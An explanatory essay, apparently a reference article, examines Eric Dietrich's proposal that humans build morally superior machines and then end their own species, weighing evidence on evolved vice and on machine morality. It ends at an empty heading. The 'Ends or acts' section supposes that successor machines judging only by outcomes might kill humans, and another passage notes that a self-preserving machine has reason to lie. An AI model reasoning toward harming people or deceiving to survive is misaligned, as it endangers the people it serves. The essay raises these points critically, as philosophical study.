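# Eric Dietrich's argument that morally better machines should succeed humanity

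## Eric Dietrich and his proposal

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, argues that people should build a race of intelligent machines that keep what is good in humanity but lack the vices that evolution left in it. He argues that once these machines exist, humans should bring about their own extinction and leave the Earth to them. He calls the machines Homo sapiens 2.0, and he published versions of the argument in 2001, 2007 and 2011.

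Dietrich appears to mean his proposal literally. In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, the 2011 version, he grants that the claim may look outrageous and then calls it "a conclusion born of good, old-fashioned rationality". A reader could take the proposal for a joke because one heading in the 2007 version, "A Modest Proposal", borrows the title of Jonathan Swift's 1729 satire.

### Career

Dietrich worked as an engineer before he became a professor. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2017), he earned a degree in mathematics from the University of Wyoming in 1976 and a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Arizona in 1985. From 1981 to 1984 he worked in the artificial intelligence (AI) unit of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, and during that time he co-wrote a paper on a program for managing a space station's energy. He then helped found an applied AI laboratory at a firm in Colorado. After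 two years as a researcher at New Mexico State University, he joined Binghamton in 1988 and became a full professor in 2003. Binghamton University lists him in its directory, and the author note to a 2026 book gives him the same post.

In 1988 he also became founding editor of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI). He was still its editor-in-chief in June 2017, when he last revised the CV. Two of the four printings of his proposal appeared in that journal.

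Dietrich first researched cognitive science, and he directed Binghamton's graduate program in philosophy, computers and cognitive science from 1997 to 2001. The university closed its graduate program in cognitive science in 2000, and he turned mainly to philosophy. Evolution was a steady side interest. He taught a course called "The Evolution of Immorality" with two biologists, Anne Clark and David Wilson, and in 2003 they published a paper on the place of moral reasoning in evolutionary psychology. His proposal draws on two subjects he had taught, machine intelligence and the evolution of human immorality.

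### Computationalism

The technical half rests on computationalism, the theory that thinking is a kind of computation, so that a machine running the right algorithms would think. *Computationalism* (Dietrich, 1990) states the theory as the hypothesis that cognition is the computation of functions, which are rules that assign an output to each input. Dietrich limits the hypothesis to functions that some step-by-step procedure could compute.

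He illustrates it with two devices that both give 28 when someone enters 4 × 7. The first adds up four sevens. The second looks up the entry for 4 and 7 in a stored table of products. Dietrich says only the first is a multiplier. Its procedure works for any pair of numbers that its memory can hold, a property he calls productivity. The second device lacks this property because it can only give answers that somebody worked out beforehand and put in.

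From this he builds a stricter definition. A physical system S computes a function F if F breaks down into a chain of simpler functions, each taking the previous one's output as its input:

F = gₙ ∘ … ∘ g₂ ∘ g₁

The chain must be productive. S must pass through physical states that an interpretation matches in order with the chain's inputs and outputs, and the theorist must already understand the simpler functions. In the adding device, each step adds seven to a running total, and the memory's states represent 0, 7, 14, 21 and 28 in turn. A computationalist pictures a mind as working the same way, with a task such as recognising a face or following a proof in place of the multiplication.

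Dietrich insists that this is an empirical thesis and could be false. It does not specify which functions thinking consists of or tie the mind to the serial computers of the late twentieth century, and he thought it compatible with the highly parallel networks that other researchers were then studying. He concluded from it that people and computers both have intentionality, the capacity of a thought to be about something, and that neither makes decisions, if a decision is a willed choice among alternatives. The second conclusion seems to conflict with his later argument that people have a duty to choose their own replacement, and he does not reconcile the two in either the 2007 essay or the 2011 chapter.

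He continued the defence in *Thinking Computers and Virtual Persons* (1994), a collection he edited on whether a machine's states can be about anything. Philosophie.ch's bibliography *Eric Dietrich* lists two pieces by him in the volume, one of them again titled "Computationalism".

Harnad (1990) criticized the theory early on in *Against Computational Hermeneutics*, an invited commentary on Dietrich's paper. He objected that something people can describe as thinking need not really think. Anyone can say that a thermostat turns on the furnace because it feels cold, but that does not give it a feeling. Dietrich's multiplier partly answers this objection, because a device must do more than produce the right outputs to count. But his definition still depends on an interpretation of the system's states, and he accepts that explanations of this kind are relative to what theorists find satisfactory.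 Harnad was writing eleven years before the first version of the proposal and was not discussing it. If he is right, though, people might build successors that everyone describes as kind but that feel nothing for anyone.

The proposal needs computationalism to make a machine with a human-level mind possible in principle and to suggest that people could edit such a mind. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, Dietrich reasons that if the theory is correct, the discovery of the mind's algorithms is "only a matter of time", and that people could then remove at least some of the parts that make humans behave abominably. Neither conclusion follows from the theory alone. By Dietrich's own account in 1990, computationalism does not specify which functions to look for, so it does not guarantee that anyone will find them. And even if a mind consists entirely of functions, cruelty might not be a separate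 function that an engineer could remove.

### The texts, 2001 to 2011

The argument first appeared in 2001 as "Homo sapiens 2.0: Why we should build the better robots of our nature", a six-page editorial in JETAI (volume 13, issue 4). In August 2006 Dietrich gave a keynote address, "After the humans are gone", at the North American Computers and Philosophy Conference. JETAI published the address in 2007 (volume 19, issue 1, pages 55 to 67), and the magazine *Philosophy Now* ran a four-page essay under the same title in its May/June 2007 issue. Dietrich's manuscript of *After the Humans are Gone*, which has full references, matches the magazine essay almost sentence for sentence. Its most useful addition is a pointer to the 2001 editorial for a fuller treatment of sexism and racism.

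The last version, *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011), has a new subtitle, "Building the Better Robots of Our Nature". It is an eight-page chapter, the 31st in *Machine Ethics*, which Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson edited for Cambridge University Press. Editorials, keynotes, magazine pieces and invited chapters are short and fairly free forms, which may be why Dietrich gives some of his boldest premises only a sentence or two.

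In 2007 Dietrich opens his argument with the damage that people do to other species. He cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species could be gone in a hundred years at current rates of destruction, and he compares humans to asteroids. He then turns to what people do to each other. In 2011 he opens with a duty of moral improvement instead and reduces the ecological case to a few remarks.

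The larger change is in Dietrich's view of what would make the machines good. In 2007 he wants engineers to install "our best moral theories" in them, so that they never treat some beings as mattering less than others without a good reason. By these he means theories on which moral truths hold everywhere and cover every being fairly. His example is the rule against harming others, which he thinks has exceptions only in unusual cases, such as dealing with a defective machine. In 2011 he says that a moral machine needs sympathy as well as theory. He argues that concern for others does not come from intelligence, since plenty of intelligent people are evil, and that sympathy is a felt emotion and therefore requires consciousness.

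The 2007 and 2011 accounts overlap, because Dietrich already expected the machines in the 2007 essay to be conscious and to have hopes and cares. They differ in how the machines would be built. In the 2007 essay, people copy the human mind and take the bad parts out, whereas in the 2011 chapter they build an intelligent machine and make sure that it comes to care. The 2011 chapter also leaves out Weinberg's Problem, the worry that the universe seems more pointless the better science explains it, which took up about half of the 2007 essay.

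Dietrich does not seem to have revised the proposal since. His 2015 book *Excellent Beauty* develops a theme from his 2007 reply to Weinberg's Problem. According to his web page, the book argues that science, rather than religion, is the deepest source of enduring mysteries. In 2021 he and four co-authors published a history of philosophers' arguments against human-level machine intelligence. The second edition, *Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Dietrich, Fields, Sullins and colleagues, adds chapters on large language models. It includes a chapter titled "Could Embodied AIs be Ethical Agents?", but neither the contents list nor the publisher's description mentions machine successors or human extinction. None of the later works listed on his CV or university profile refers to the subject in its title.

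### The Copernican turn

In 2011, Dietrich explained what makes one being more moral than another using a model of how a child grows up. The child first learns that other people are real beings with fears, hopes and pains like its own. It then takes the difficult step of reasoning that since others are like it, and it matters, others matter too. Dietrich calls this step the Copernican turn, after Copernicus's removal of the Earth from the centre of the universe in 1543. Someone who has made the turn sees that they have duties because others matter, and comes to care about others' flourishing.

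Dietrich says the turn comes in degrees, and the more fully a being completes it, the more moral that being is. This gives him one scale for individuals, societies and eventually machines. Societies move along it slowly. He points out that 150 years ago whole societies still thought slavery decent, and that people still practise it widely although every nation has outlawed it.

Dietrich denies that the Copernican turn is purely a matter of reason, a view he attributes to Kant. He sides more with Hume, giving sympathy a role. The chapter is not quite consistent about that role. Dietrich first treats sympathy as part of the turn, but later says that the turn by itself produces sympathy. The difference may matter little to a human reader, but for someone building a machine it determines whether they must include sympathy from the start or can expect it to develop on its own once the machine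 has drawn the right generalisation.

### The argument in seven steps

Dietrich writes in continuous prose. Laid out as numbered steps, and drawing mainly on the 2011 chapter, his argument runs as follows.

1. People have a duty to become more moral, so as to do less harm to each other and to other living things.
2. Evolution limits how far people can improve.
3. Human-level intelligence, with its art and science, is worth preserving.
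4. Machines could have that intelligence without humanity's evolved vices.
5. So people have a duty to build such machines.
6. Once the machines exist, the continued existence of humans is at best pointless and at worst harmful.
7. So people should bring about their own extinction.

Dietrich supports (1) by arguing that people have a duty to improve morally, whereas getting better at mathematics or music is welcome but optional. His reason is that people who fall short of morality do horrible things every day, and a horrible act is by definition one that nobody should do.

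In (2) he claims that humans are morally bounded, meaning that evolution set a moral level beyond which they are unlikely to grow. His explanation covers common wrongs such as lying, discrimination, rape and child abuse, but not figures like Hitler and Pol Pot.

Premise (3) keeps the argument from supporting immediate extinction. In 2007 Dietrich wrote that the harm people do to the planet already supports a moral case for extinguishing themselves soon, but he added that "humankind shouldn't just go extinct", because art and science would go too. The machines are meant to carry these on. He granted that the good in humanity justified its survival before human-level AI became a real possibility.

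The move to (5) is not straightforward, because the duty in (1) is a duty to improve one's own conduct. A man who ought to drink less, for example, does not meet that duty by raising a sober son. The move is easier to justify if what matters is the total amount of harm in the world, no matter who causes it. Dietrich suggests this view when he says that the point of moral growth is to harm as few living things as possible, but he does not argue for reading the duty this way.

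Dietrich hardly defends (6) separately. He writes that it will be obvious that the machines are better, and the rest is supposed to follow. But the two halves of the premise support (7) differently. If human existence were harmful, that would be a reason to end it. If it were merely pointless, there would be one less reason to continue it, but (7) would still require a reason to end it.

Dietrich says little about how the species would end, only that people could leave "with some dignity". He expects morally superior machines not to kill anyone, so humans would have to end their own species. He does not specify whether they would do this by having no more children or by some faster means.

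## Does evolution limit how moral people can become?

### Species loss

Dietrich supports his second premise, that evolution limits how far people can improve, by pointing to the harm they do. Writing in 2007, he began with harm to other species, calling humanity an extinction event. He reported that, according to some biologists, up to 20 percent of living species could die out within 30 years. He also cited E. O. Wilson's estimate that half could die out within a century.

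The usual source for current figures is the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List, which grades species by their risk of extinction. The 2026 edition covers 175,909 species and lists 49,505 of them (28 percent) as threatened, according to Discover Magazine. Noticias Ambientales' *Last year 44 species were declared extinct* reported that the share among amphibians is 41 percent, so Dietrich's figure of one third was, if anything, low.

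But a threatened species still exists. The World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) reported 873 recorded extinctions since 1500, less than 1 percent of the almost 106,000 species then on the list. The true share could be higher, because some species die out before anyone describes them, but the recorded losses are far too slow to eliminate a fifth of all species by 2037.

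Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, looked at larger groups and found that 102 genera, ten families and two orders had died out in 500 years. Most of the lost genera were mammals or birds. The loss of families is still fast by Dietrich's own baseline, a natural rate of two to four per million years. Ten families in 500 years is equivalent to 20,000 per million years, at least 5,000 times the natural rate. The comparison is rough, since the baseline comes from fossils and 500 years is a very short sample. Whether the losses amount to a mass extinction depends partly on how the term is defined, and *A Sixth Mass Extinction?*, a 2024 paper, notes that scientists have no agreed definition.

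So Dietrich was right that people are destroying species unusually fast, but the 20 percent figure looks far too high. His premise also requires the destructive behaviour to be "entrenched", and the evidence for that is mixed. Nitnaware (2026), in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, reported that the world's sei whale population has roughly tripled since the 1970s thanks to international protection. People stopped killing most of the whales without any change in human nature. But the same Red List update carried a stark warning about other species, according to Euronews' *How sei whales and Arabian oryx came back from the brink* (2026).

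### Ordinary wrongdoing

Dietrich wrote in 2011 that humans are "genetically hardwired to be immoral", though he added that they are hardwired to be moral too. He applies the claim about immorality only to common wrongs and leaves out figures like Hitler, because he thinks science has no good explanation of such people beyond broken minds and rare circumstances. But Hitler needed many thousands of ordinary people to carry out his orders, and Dietrich's account of group hostility ought to apply to them.

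Dietrich traces common vices to evolved preferences for kin, for one's own group and for mating. He says these preferences evolved to keep the species going. Most biologists would object that natural selection usually favours traits that help individuals reproduce, whether or not the species benefits. This mistake does not ruin his argument, because the vices would still be products of evolution.

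### Stepfathers

As evidence about kin, Dietrich says that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed. He compares stepfathers to male langurs, monkeys that kill the infants of the previous dominant male when they take over a troop. His source is *Homicide*, a 1988 book by the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson.

Daly and Wilson (2001), in *An assessment of some proposed exceptions to the phenomenon of nepotistic discrimination*, examined police records of children under five whom fathers had beaten to death in Canada from 1974 to 1990. They combined these with census and survey data on how many children lived with each kind of father.

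| | Genetic fathers | Stepfathers |
|---|---|---|
| Children living with them, average year | 1,665,000 | 10,000 |
| Children beaten to death, 1974–1990 | 74 | 55 |
| Deaths per million children per year | 2.6 | 321.6 |

The risk from stepfathers was about 123 times as high as the risk from genetic fathers, but it was still low. At 321.6 per million, or about 1 in 3,100, roughly three of the 10,000 young stepchildren died this way in an average year. The relative risk is so large because the risk from genetic fathers was tiny, about 1 in 385,000.

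These killings are therefore not common behaviour in Dietrich's sense, which requires that an act fall "within the bump of the bell curve". Daly and Wilson treat them as the extreme end of a milder and more widespread tendency for stepparents to feel less affection for a child than genetic parents do. They also reject the comparison with langurs, arguing that the killing of stepchildren, unlike infanticide in animals, is "certainly not an adaptation" because it is irregular, often does the killer serious harm and brings no demonstrated benefit. They see it as a by-product of parents' preference for their own offspring. Other animals also vary in how they treat a new mate's young, which they may kill, ignore or adopt, according to *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates* (2022).

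Researchers still dispute how large the effect is and what causes it. The philosopher David Buller suggested that officials are simply more likely to detect and record abuse by stepparents. Daly and Wilson rejected this idea in *Reply to David Buller*, and their earlier paper had already given a good reason to doubt it. The excess risk grows with the severity of the harm, whereas a recording bias should matter least for deaths.

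A more serious challenge came from Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson, in *Child homicides by stepfathers* (2019). They compared official homicide records for England and Wales from 2000 to 2015 with three large surveys of family composition. Genetic fathers killed 176 children under five and stepfathers killed 50, but after accounting for how many children lived with each, the odds of being killed were about 16 times as high for stepfathers as for genetic fathers. The police, however, sometimes recorded a mother's casual boyfriend as a stepfather, while the surveys counted only men who lived with the child. The figure fell to 11 when the researchers included only live-in fathers. It fell to about six when they also adjusted for the fathers' ages, because young men kill more often and stepfathers tend to be younger. Older children living with a stepfather faced no extra risk.

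The estimate of six is imprecise because it rests on only 11 killings by live-in stepfathers. Daly (2022) replied in *“Cinderella Effects” in Lethal Child Abuse Are Genuine and Large* that many studies in several countries had found effects of 100-fold or more for fatal beatings of very young children. Nobes (2023) stood by the lower estimates in *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the “Cinderella effect”* but agreed that young stepchildren are at increased risk.

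Daly and Wilson's best evidence that the step-relationship itself matters comes from homes where abusers lived with both stepchildren and their own children. Abusers singled out the stepchildren in 9 of 10 such families in one Canadian city and 19 of 22 in another. Nobes and colleagues propose that the danger is greatest in a man's first year with a child, before he has formed a bond. That could explain some of the singling out, because a man has usually known his own child since birth.

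Dietrich's argument depends less on the cause of this behaviour than on whether it can change, and it evidently can. British stepfathers killed 131 children under five between 1977 and 1990, about nine a year, but only 50 between 2000 and 2015, about three a year. Nobes and colleagues could not fully explain the fall, but human genes did not change in that time. Daly and Wilson calculated a rate of 31.7 killings per million stepchildren aged one to four in Sweden. They suggested that the Swedish welfare state may relieve stepparents of obligations they would otherwise resent. Neither their 2001 paper nor the one by Nobes and colleagues mentions Dietrich.

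### Group hostility

Dietrich attributes racism to group selection, a process in which cooperative groups outcompete others, so that traits useful to the group spread even when they harm the individual. He argues that group selection produced kindness within groups and animosity between them. He says the tendency to dislike outsiders is genetic, but which outsiders a person dislikes depends on history.

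Biologists have argued about group selection since the 1960s. George Williams contended in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that selection among individuals or genes could explain nearly all the supposed cases of it. David Sloan Wilson, a biologist who taught with Dietrich, is one of the theory's leading defenders. Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the process, because in many models researchers can treat the same evolutionary change as selection between groups or as selection among related individuals.

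Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles offered some support for Dietrich's version in 2007. In their computer simulations, generosity towards one's own group and hostility towards others spread together, because groups with plenty of both won wars. Neither trait did well alone. The simulations show only that human hostility could have evolved this way.

Dietrich's argument does not depend on group selection, though. The tendency he describes could have evolved because individuals gained from forming alliances, and it would be just as old. His argument does require the tendency to be hard to change, and an experiment by Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2001) makes that less certain. Participants saw men from two rival basketball teams making remarks in an argument, then tried to recall who had said what. People tend to confuse speakers they have put in the same category. When shirt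 colours marked the teams, participants confused teammates more often and men of the same race less often, after less than four minutes of exposure. This is only indirect evidence about racism, because people can sort others by race without hating them. The result fits Dietrich's remark that the choice of outsiders is an accident, but it also suggests that people can quickly change whom they count as outsiders.

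### Rape

Dietrich relies on *A Natural History of Rape* (2000) by Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer for the third preference. He says that most victims are between 16 and 22, that most rapists are young men, that few victims suffer severe lasting injuries, and that rape occurs in every human culture and in many other species. He concludes that rape is either an adaptation for mating or a by-product of such adaptations, and that either way it is "part of the human blue-print".

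The biologists Jerry Coyne and Andrew Berry criticized Thornhill and Palmer's book in *Nature* the year it came out. They cited an American survey in which 29 percent of victims were under 11, although girls of that age made up about 15 percent of the female population. If rape were an adaptation for fathering children, one would expect men not to choose victims who cannot conceive. Eric Alden Smith, Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and Kim Hill (2001) estimated how much reproductive success a young man would gain and lose by committing rape among the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay. Using partly assumed values, they found that the loss was about ten times the gain. Both groups of critics were responding to Thornhill and Palmer, not to Dietrich.

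The hypothesis that rape is a by-product of other evolved traits is harder to refute because it claims much less. Reading is a by-product of evolved eyesight and language, yet whole populations have lived without it. If rape is a by-product in the same sense, we can't infer from this whether societies can get rid of it. Thornhill and Palmer, Dietrich's main source on rape, did not think it inevitable. They proposed the kind of education that Dietrich dismisses, in which young men would learn about the evolutionary origins of their sexual impulses, perhaps as a condition of getting a driving licence.

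Rates of rape also vary widely. The anthropologist Peggy Reeves Sanday (1981) classed rape as rare or absent in 47 percent of the 95 tribal societies for which she found usable reports. Field reports can miss a hidden crime, so her study does not refute Dietrich's claim that no society is free of rape. In the United States, the Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated from household surveys that sexual violence against women and girls aged 12 or older fell by 58 percent between 1995 and 2010.

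### Can people change an evolved trait?

Dietrich treats three claims about each vice as one: that it evolved, that it is common and that people cannot remove it. The first two may be true without the third. Sexual desire evolved and is nearly universal, for example, but contraception has largely separated it from having children. A trait can also be common without having evolved, as reading is. His evidence mostly supports the first two claims, but his conclusion depends on the third.

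The long-run record of violence counts against the third. The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) estimated that England had about 23 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and about one in the twentieth. Steven Pinker gathered many such trends in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), whose title borrows the same phrase from Lincoln as Dietrich's subtitle. Pinker accepts that violent impulses evolved but argues that governments, trade and reasoning have restrained them. His case is weaker for war, because large wars are so rare that a few peaceful decades may be luck.

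Slavery shows a similar change. In 1860, about 13 percent of the US population was enslaved. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 50 million people worldwide, about 0.6 percent of humanity, were in forced labour or forced marriage in 2021. The two figures measure different things, but slavery has gone from a legal institution to a crime. Dietrich accepts this history and replies that moral growth is slow. But slow growth is not evidence of a limit. He has a better case with animals, which his morality also includes. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, several times as many as in the early 1960s.

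The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell explain how people could change this much despite an evolved vice. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that hostility to outsiders develops only where people meet signs of the dangers their ancestors faced, such as infectious disease, scarce resources and attacks by other groups. In safer and richer societies, people can extend moral concern to strangers and even to animals. On this view, evolution did not set a fixed limit on how moral people can become, which depends heavily on the conditions they live in. Buchanan and Powell are responding to conservative thinkers who use evolution to argue against ambitious moral reform. Dietrich is not a conservative of this kind, but he shares the premise that evolution sets such a limit.

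Buchanan and Powell's theory has the worrying implication that hostility could return if conditions worsened. A defender of Dietrich could argue from this that people will never be reliably good. That claim is more plausible than Dietrich's own, but it concerns how secure moral progress is, not how far it can go.

### Education

In 2007 Dietrich wrote that if the evolutionary theories are right, teaching people to be more moral "either will not work, or will require draconian social measures". He invited optimists to try it anyway. By 2011 he thought it obvious that education and good upbringing do not work.

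This is hard to reconcile with the Copernican turn, which he describes as something that people learn. In one experiment, home visits by nurses also reduced child abuse, one of the vices that Dietrich says upbringing cannot change. David Olds and colleagues randomly assigned pregnant women around Elmira, New York, to receive the visits or not. Fifteen years later, the mothers whom nurses had visited through their child's second year averaged 0.29 verified reports of child abuse or neglect, against 0.54 in the comparison group. The visits had little effect in homes with frequent domestic violence.

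Dietrich's objection that moral improvement would require harsh measures is stronger. The United States ended slavery only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. But many other reforms needed only laws, police or money, and killings by British stepfathers fell without a draconian state. The objection is also odd coming from Dietrich, because ending the human species would be more drastic than any programme of moral education.

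### Improving people by biomedical means

Even if teaching had failed, people might be able to change the biology behind their vices. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu give a diagnosis similar to Dietrich's, although they were not writing about him. They argue that human morality evolved in small groups, so people care most about those near them and about the near future, while modern technology lets a few people harm millions. They accept that education helps but doubt that it will work fast enough, and they recommend research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and a sense of justice.

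No treatment for making people more moral is ready. Oxytocin, a hormone that can increase trust, was an early candidate, but Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2010) found that it made men more generous mainly towards their own group. Such a drug could worsen the bias that Dietrich blames for racism. The philosopher John Harris objects that a treatment that made people unable to do wrong would take away a freedom that gives good conduct its value. Persson and Savulescu answer that a person with stronger moral motives would be no less free than someone who is kind by nature.

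Dietrich does not consider this option in either the 2007 essay or the 2011 chapter. The omission matters because his 2007 plan is to copy the human mind without its bad parts, and anyone who understood the mind well enough to do that would also know what to change in people. Altering a living brain might still be harder than editing a program, and the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that making new beings would be easier than repairing people. But then engineering, rather than evolution, would limit how moral people can become.

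## Could machines be morally better than people?

If engineering limits how moral people can become, it also limits how moral machines can become. Dietrich is optimistic about machines, though. In about a page of the 2011 chapter, he argues that a machine with human-level intelligence would be conscious and would come to feel sympathy. He thinks it would immediately extend this sympathy to every being and would therefore not kill people.

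### Consciousness "for free"

Dietrich admits that nobody knows what produces consciousness, and he allows that dualism, the view that the mind is not purely physical, may be true. But he thinks engineers can ignore the problem. He argues that humans are machines made of meat that are both intelligent and conscious, and infers that a machine with human-level intelligence would be conscious without any extra engineering. He thinks even a robot cockroach would almost certainly be conscious.

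The inference is weak because even if one kind of intelligent machine is conscious, other kinds might not be, just as birds have feathers but aircraft fly without them.

The 2007 plan, in which people copy the algorithms of the human mind, gives Dietrich a better case for machine consciousness. David Chalmers, whose book *The Conscious Mind* (1996) Dietrich cites on dualism, asks readers to imagine surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. The person would go on behaving as before. If consciousness required living tissue, it would have to fade without the person noticing, which Chalmers finds implausible. But his argument covers only machines that duplicate the brain's organisation in fine detail, and language models don't. They match or beat people at many intellectual tasks, yet researchers still disagree about whether any of them is conscious, so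 Dietrich was wrong to call the matter "virtually certain".

Some philosophers would accept a machine as a moral agent based on its behaviour alone. *Moral zombies*, a paper on whether algorithms can be moral agents, replies in part that people may never build an algorithm that fully matches human moral behaviour. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* objects instead that a virtuous person acts for the right reasons and has to experience those reasons, which AI systems cannot do. These papers are about algorithms and self-driving cars rather than Dietrich's proposal, but he also assumes that morality involves feeling. If making a machine behave morally does not also make it conscious, the machines he proposes as humanity's successors might behave perfectly and still not be moral in his sense.

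### From understanding to caring

Dietrich accepts that a conscious machine would not automatically be sympathetic, but he considers this problem solved. He thinks sympathy comes from the Copernican turn, the recognition that others matter just as one does oneself, and that a machine that made this turn would feel lasting sympathy for others.

This is the weakest step in the argument. The intelligent evil people whom Dietrich cites against Kant are also a problem for his own view. A torturer knows that his victim feels pain as he would, and uses that knowledge. If the Copernican turn is only reasoning, a person or a machine could follow it and still not care. If it includes caring, any machine that makes the turn will care, but Dietrich has not explained how to get a machine to make the turn.

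The turn also starts from the thought "I matter". People hardly need convincing of this, because evolution gave them hunger, pain and a fear of death. A machine that didn't evolve this way might not care what happens to it, and would then have no self-concern to extend to others. Engineers could give it some, but self-concern is also a source of the selfishness that Dietrich wants to leave out, since a machine that badly wants to survive has a reason to lie.

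Dietrich says that moral machines would find it trivial to extend their concern as far as possible, and would do instantly what humans have not managed in 200,000 years. He says they would know that slavery is wrong as soon as they considered it. But slow reasoning was probably not the main obstacle for humans. Many slaveholders could see that slaves suffered, and kept them because it was profitable. Machines would need energy, materials and land, so their interests could conflict too. And if even robot cockroaches are conscious, concern for every conscious being would produce many conflicts that sympathy alone could not settle.

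### Ends or acts

Dietrich wrote in 2007 that the machines would be far more moral than people but would not know whether morality depends on an action's ends or on the action itself. He associates the first view with John Stuart Mill and the second with Kant, and he expects the machines to keep arguing with both philosophers. He does not seem to think this uncertainty would affect how the machines behave.

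*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) describes a case that shows that it would. A couple have been drinking at home when an argument turns violent. The woman runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if she stays, there is a 5 percent chance that her partner will kill her, and if she drives, there is a 0.1 percent chance that she will cause a crash that kills her and two other people.

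| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| She drives | 0.001 | 3 | 0.003 |

A machine that judges actions by their outcomes starts the car, because staying is about 17 times as dangerous, while a machine that treats drunk driving as wrong in itself keeps the car locked regardless of the risk. Both machines could care equally about the woman and the strangers on the road. Many followers of Kant would allow an exception here, but they would still refuse to decide every case by comparing risks.

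Dietrich's claim that the machines would not kill people depends on the same question. He says it follows from their moral superiority, but it follows only if killing the innocent is wrong in itself, not if only ends matter. In 2007 he already saw the harm people do to other species as a moral case for human extinction, and he wanted the machines to view all life on Earth "with equal favor". A machine that agreed with him on both points and judged only by ends might conclude that killing humans would save more lives than it took. Dietrich also allows the machines to harm defective machines, so he needs to explain why they would not harm bad humans.

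Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, describes a similar danger. He argues that developers must choose among three kinds of moral machine, each with serious problems. "Inhuman" agents follow moral principles without understanding them as people do, so they may apply them inhumanely. "Human-like" agents would probably repeat human moral failures, and might deserve rights that are hard to reconcile with human control. "Better-human" agents would think about morality somewhat as people do, but without faults such as selfishness and weakness of will.

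Dietrich's machines are better-human agents, although Arvan develops his objections against proposals by other writers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Steve Petersen. Arvan worries that removing some human faults could magnify others, especially zealotry. His example is Thanos, a film villain who kills half of all living things so that the rest can flourish and who attributes objections to selfish partiality. Ordinary people seldom go so far, partly because they love particular people and lack the resolve.

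Dietrich could reply that a machine unsure whether morality depends on ends or on acts should kill only when both theories permit it. That would be a sensible safeguard, but engineers would have to build it in, because it does not follow from intelligence or sympathy.

### The dispute over artificial moral agents

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are among the few critics who name Dietrich. They quote his 2001 editorial as an example of the claim that an artificial moral agent could reason better than humans. Such an agent is a machine that can make and act on moral judgements without a person deciding each case. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" requires a standard. Someone would have to know the moral truths, or at least how to learn them, before programming a machine to follow them. If a machine discovered moral truths that no human knew, people would have to take its superiority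 on faith.

This is a good objection to Dietrich's claim that it will be "obvious" that the machines are better, but a weaker objection to the claim that they could be better. A being that never rapes, enslaves or abuses children behaves better than many humans on almost any moral theory, so we don't have to settle the dispute between Kant and Mill to make that comparison.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also say that defenders of moral machines expect them to be unemotional, whereas moral judgement may require emotion. This objection does not apply to the 2011 chapter, which makes sympathy essential. They worry too that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose their own moral skills, but this would not happen under Dietrich's plan because no people would remain.

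*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies from several machine ethicists. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, the editors of *Machine Ethics*, cite Dietrich's 2001 editorial and agree that humans reason badly about ethics partly because they evolved to favour themselves and their groups. They think people could design machines without this bias.

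But the Andersons want a very different machine from Dietrich's. Theirs would follow principles learned from cases on which ethicists agree, and would lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible. They consider this an advantage because they don't want machines that can act unethically. Where the ethics is disputed, they may want a human to decide, which would be impossible in a world without humans.

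Another contributor, the roboticist Alan Winfield, warns that moral machines are unusually vulnerable to tampering. He and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. Dietrich's machines would presumably be far more complicated, but if people can edit a machine's mind to remove cruelty, someone could also edit it to restore that cruelty.

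Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, also defend artificial moral agents against van Wynsberghe and Robbins. They point out that people often have to make moral decisions before settling their disagreements, and that a self-driving car may have to do the same. Most of their case concerns machines that represent moral principles and act on them without being conscious. Dietrich's machines are "full" ethical agents, a more demanding category that also requires consciousness, intentionality and free will. Much of the case for artificial moral agents therefore does not support his proposal.

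### Do human and machine agents differ in kind?

In *Artificial moral agents*, Fossa (2018) contrasts a Continuity Approach, on which human and artificial moral agents do not differ in kind, with a Discontinuity Approach, on which they do. He treats Dietrich and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as taking the Continuity Approach to its radical conclusions. He draws on Deborah Johnson and Joanna Bryson for the Discontinuity Approach. Bryson has argued that robots should remain tools in the service of people, who are responsible for what the robots do. Fossa concludes that machine ethics has to assume continuity, but that the Discontinuity Approach gives a clearer account of what artificial moral agents are.

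Fossa explains his doubts in *Etica funzionale. Considerazioni filosofiche sulla teoria dell'agire morale artificiale* (2020). Engineers build a machine whose outputs resemble those of a person making a moral judgement. Observers first say that the machine and the person are alike in some respects, then conclude that they are the same kind of thing and dismiss the remaining differences as unimportant. He thinks nobody has justified that conclusion.

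Dietrich can answer Fossa because he considers the procedure that produces the outputs as well as the outputs themselves, as he does with his two multiplication devices. A successor that ran the same moral algorithms as a human would therefore be the same kind of agent, and Fossa would have to reject computationalism to deny this. The answer does not apply to a machine that produces humane sentences by some other process.

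### What current AI systems do

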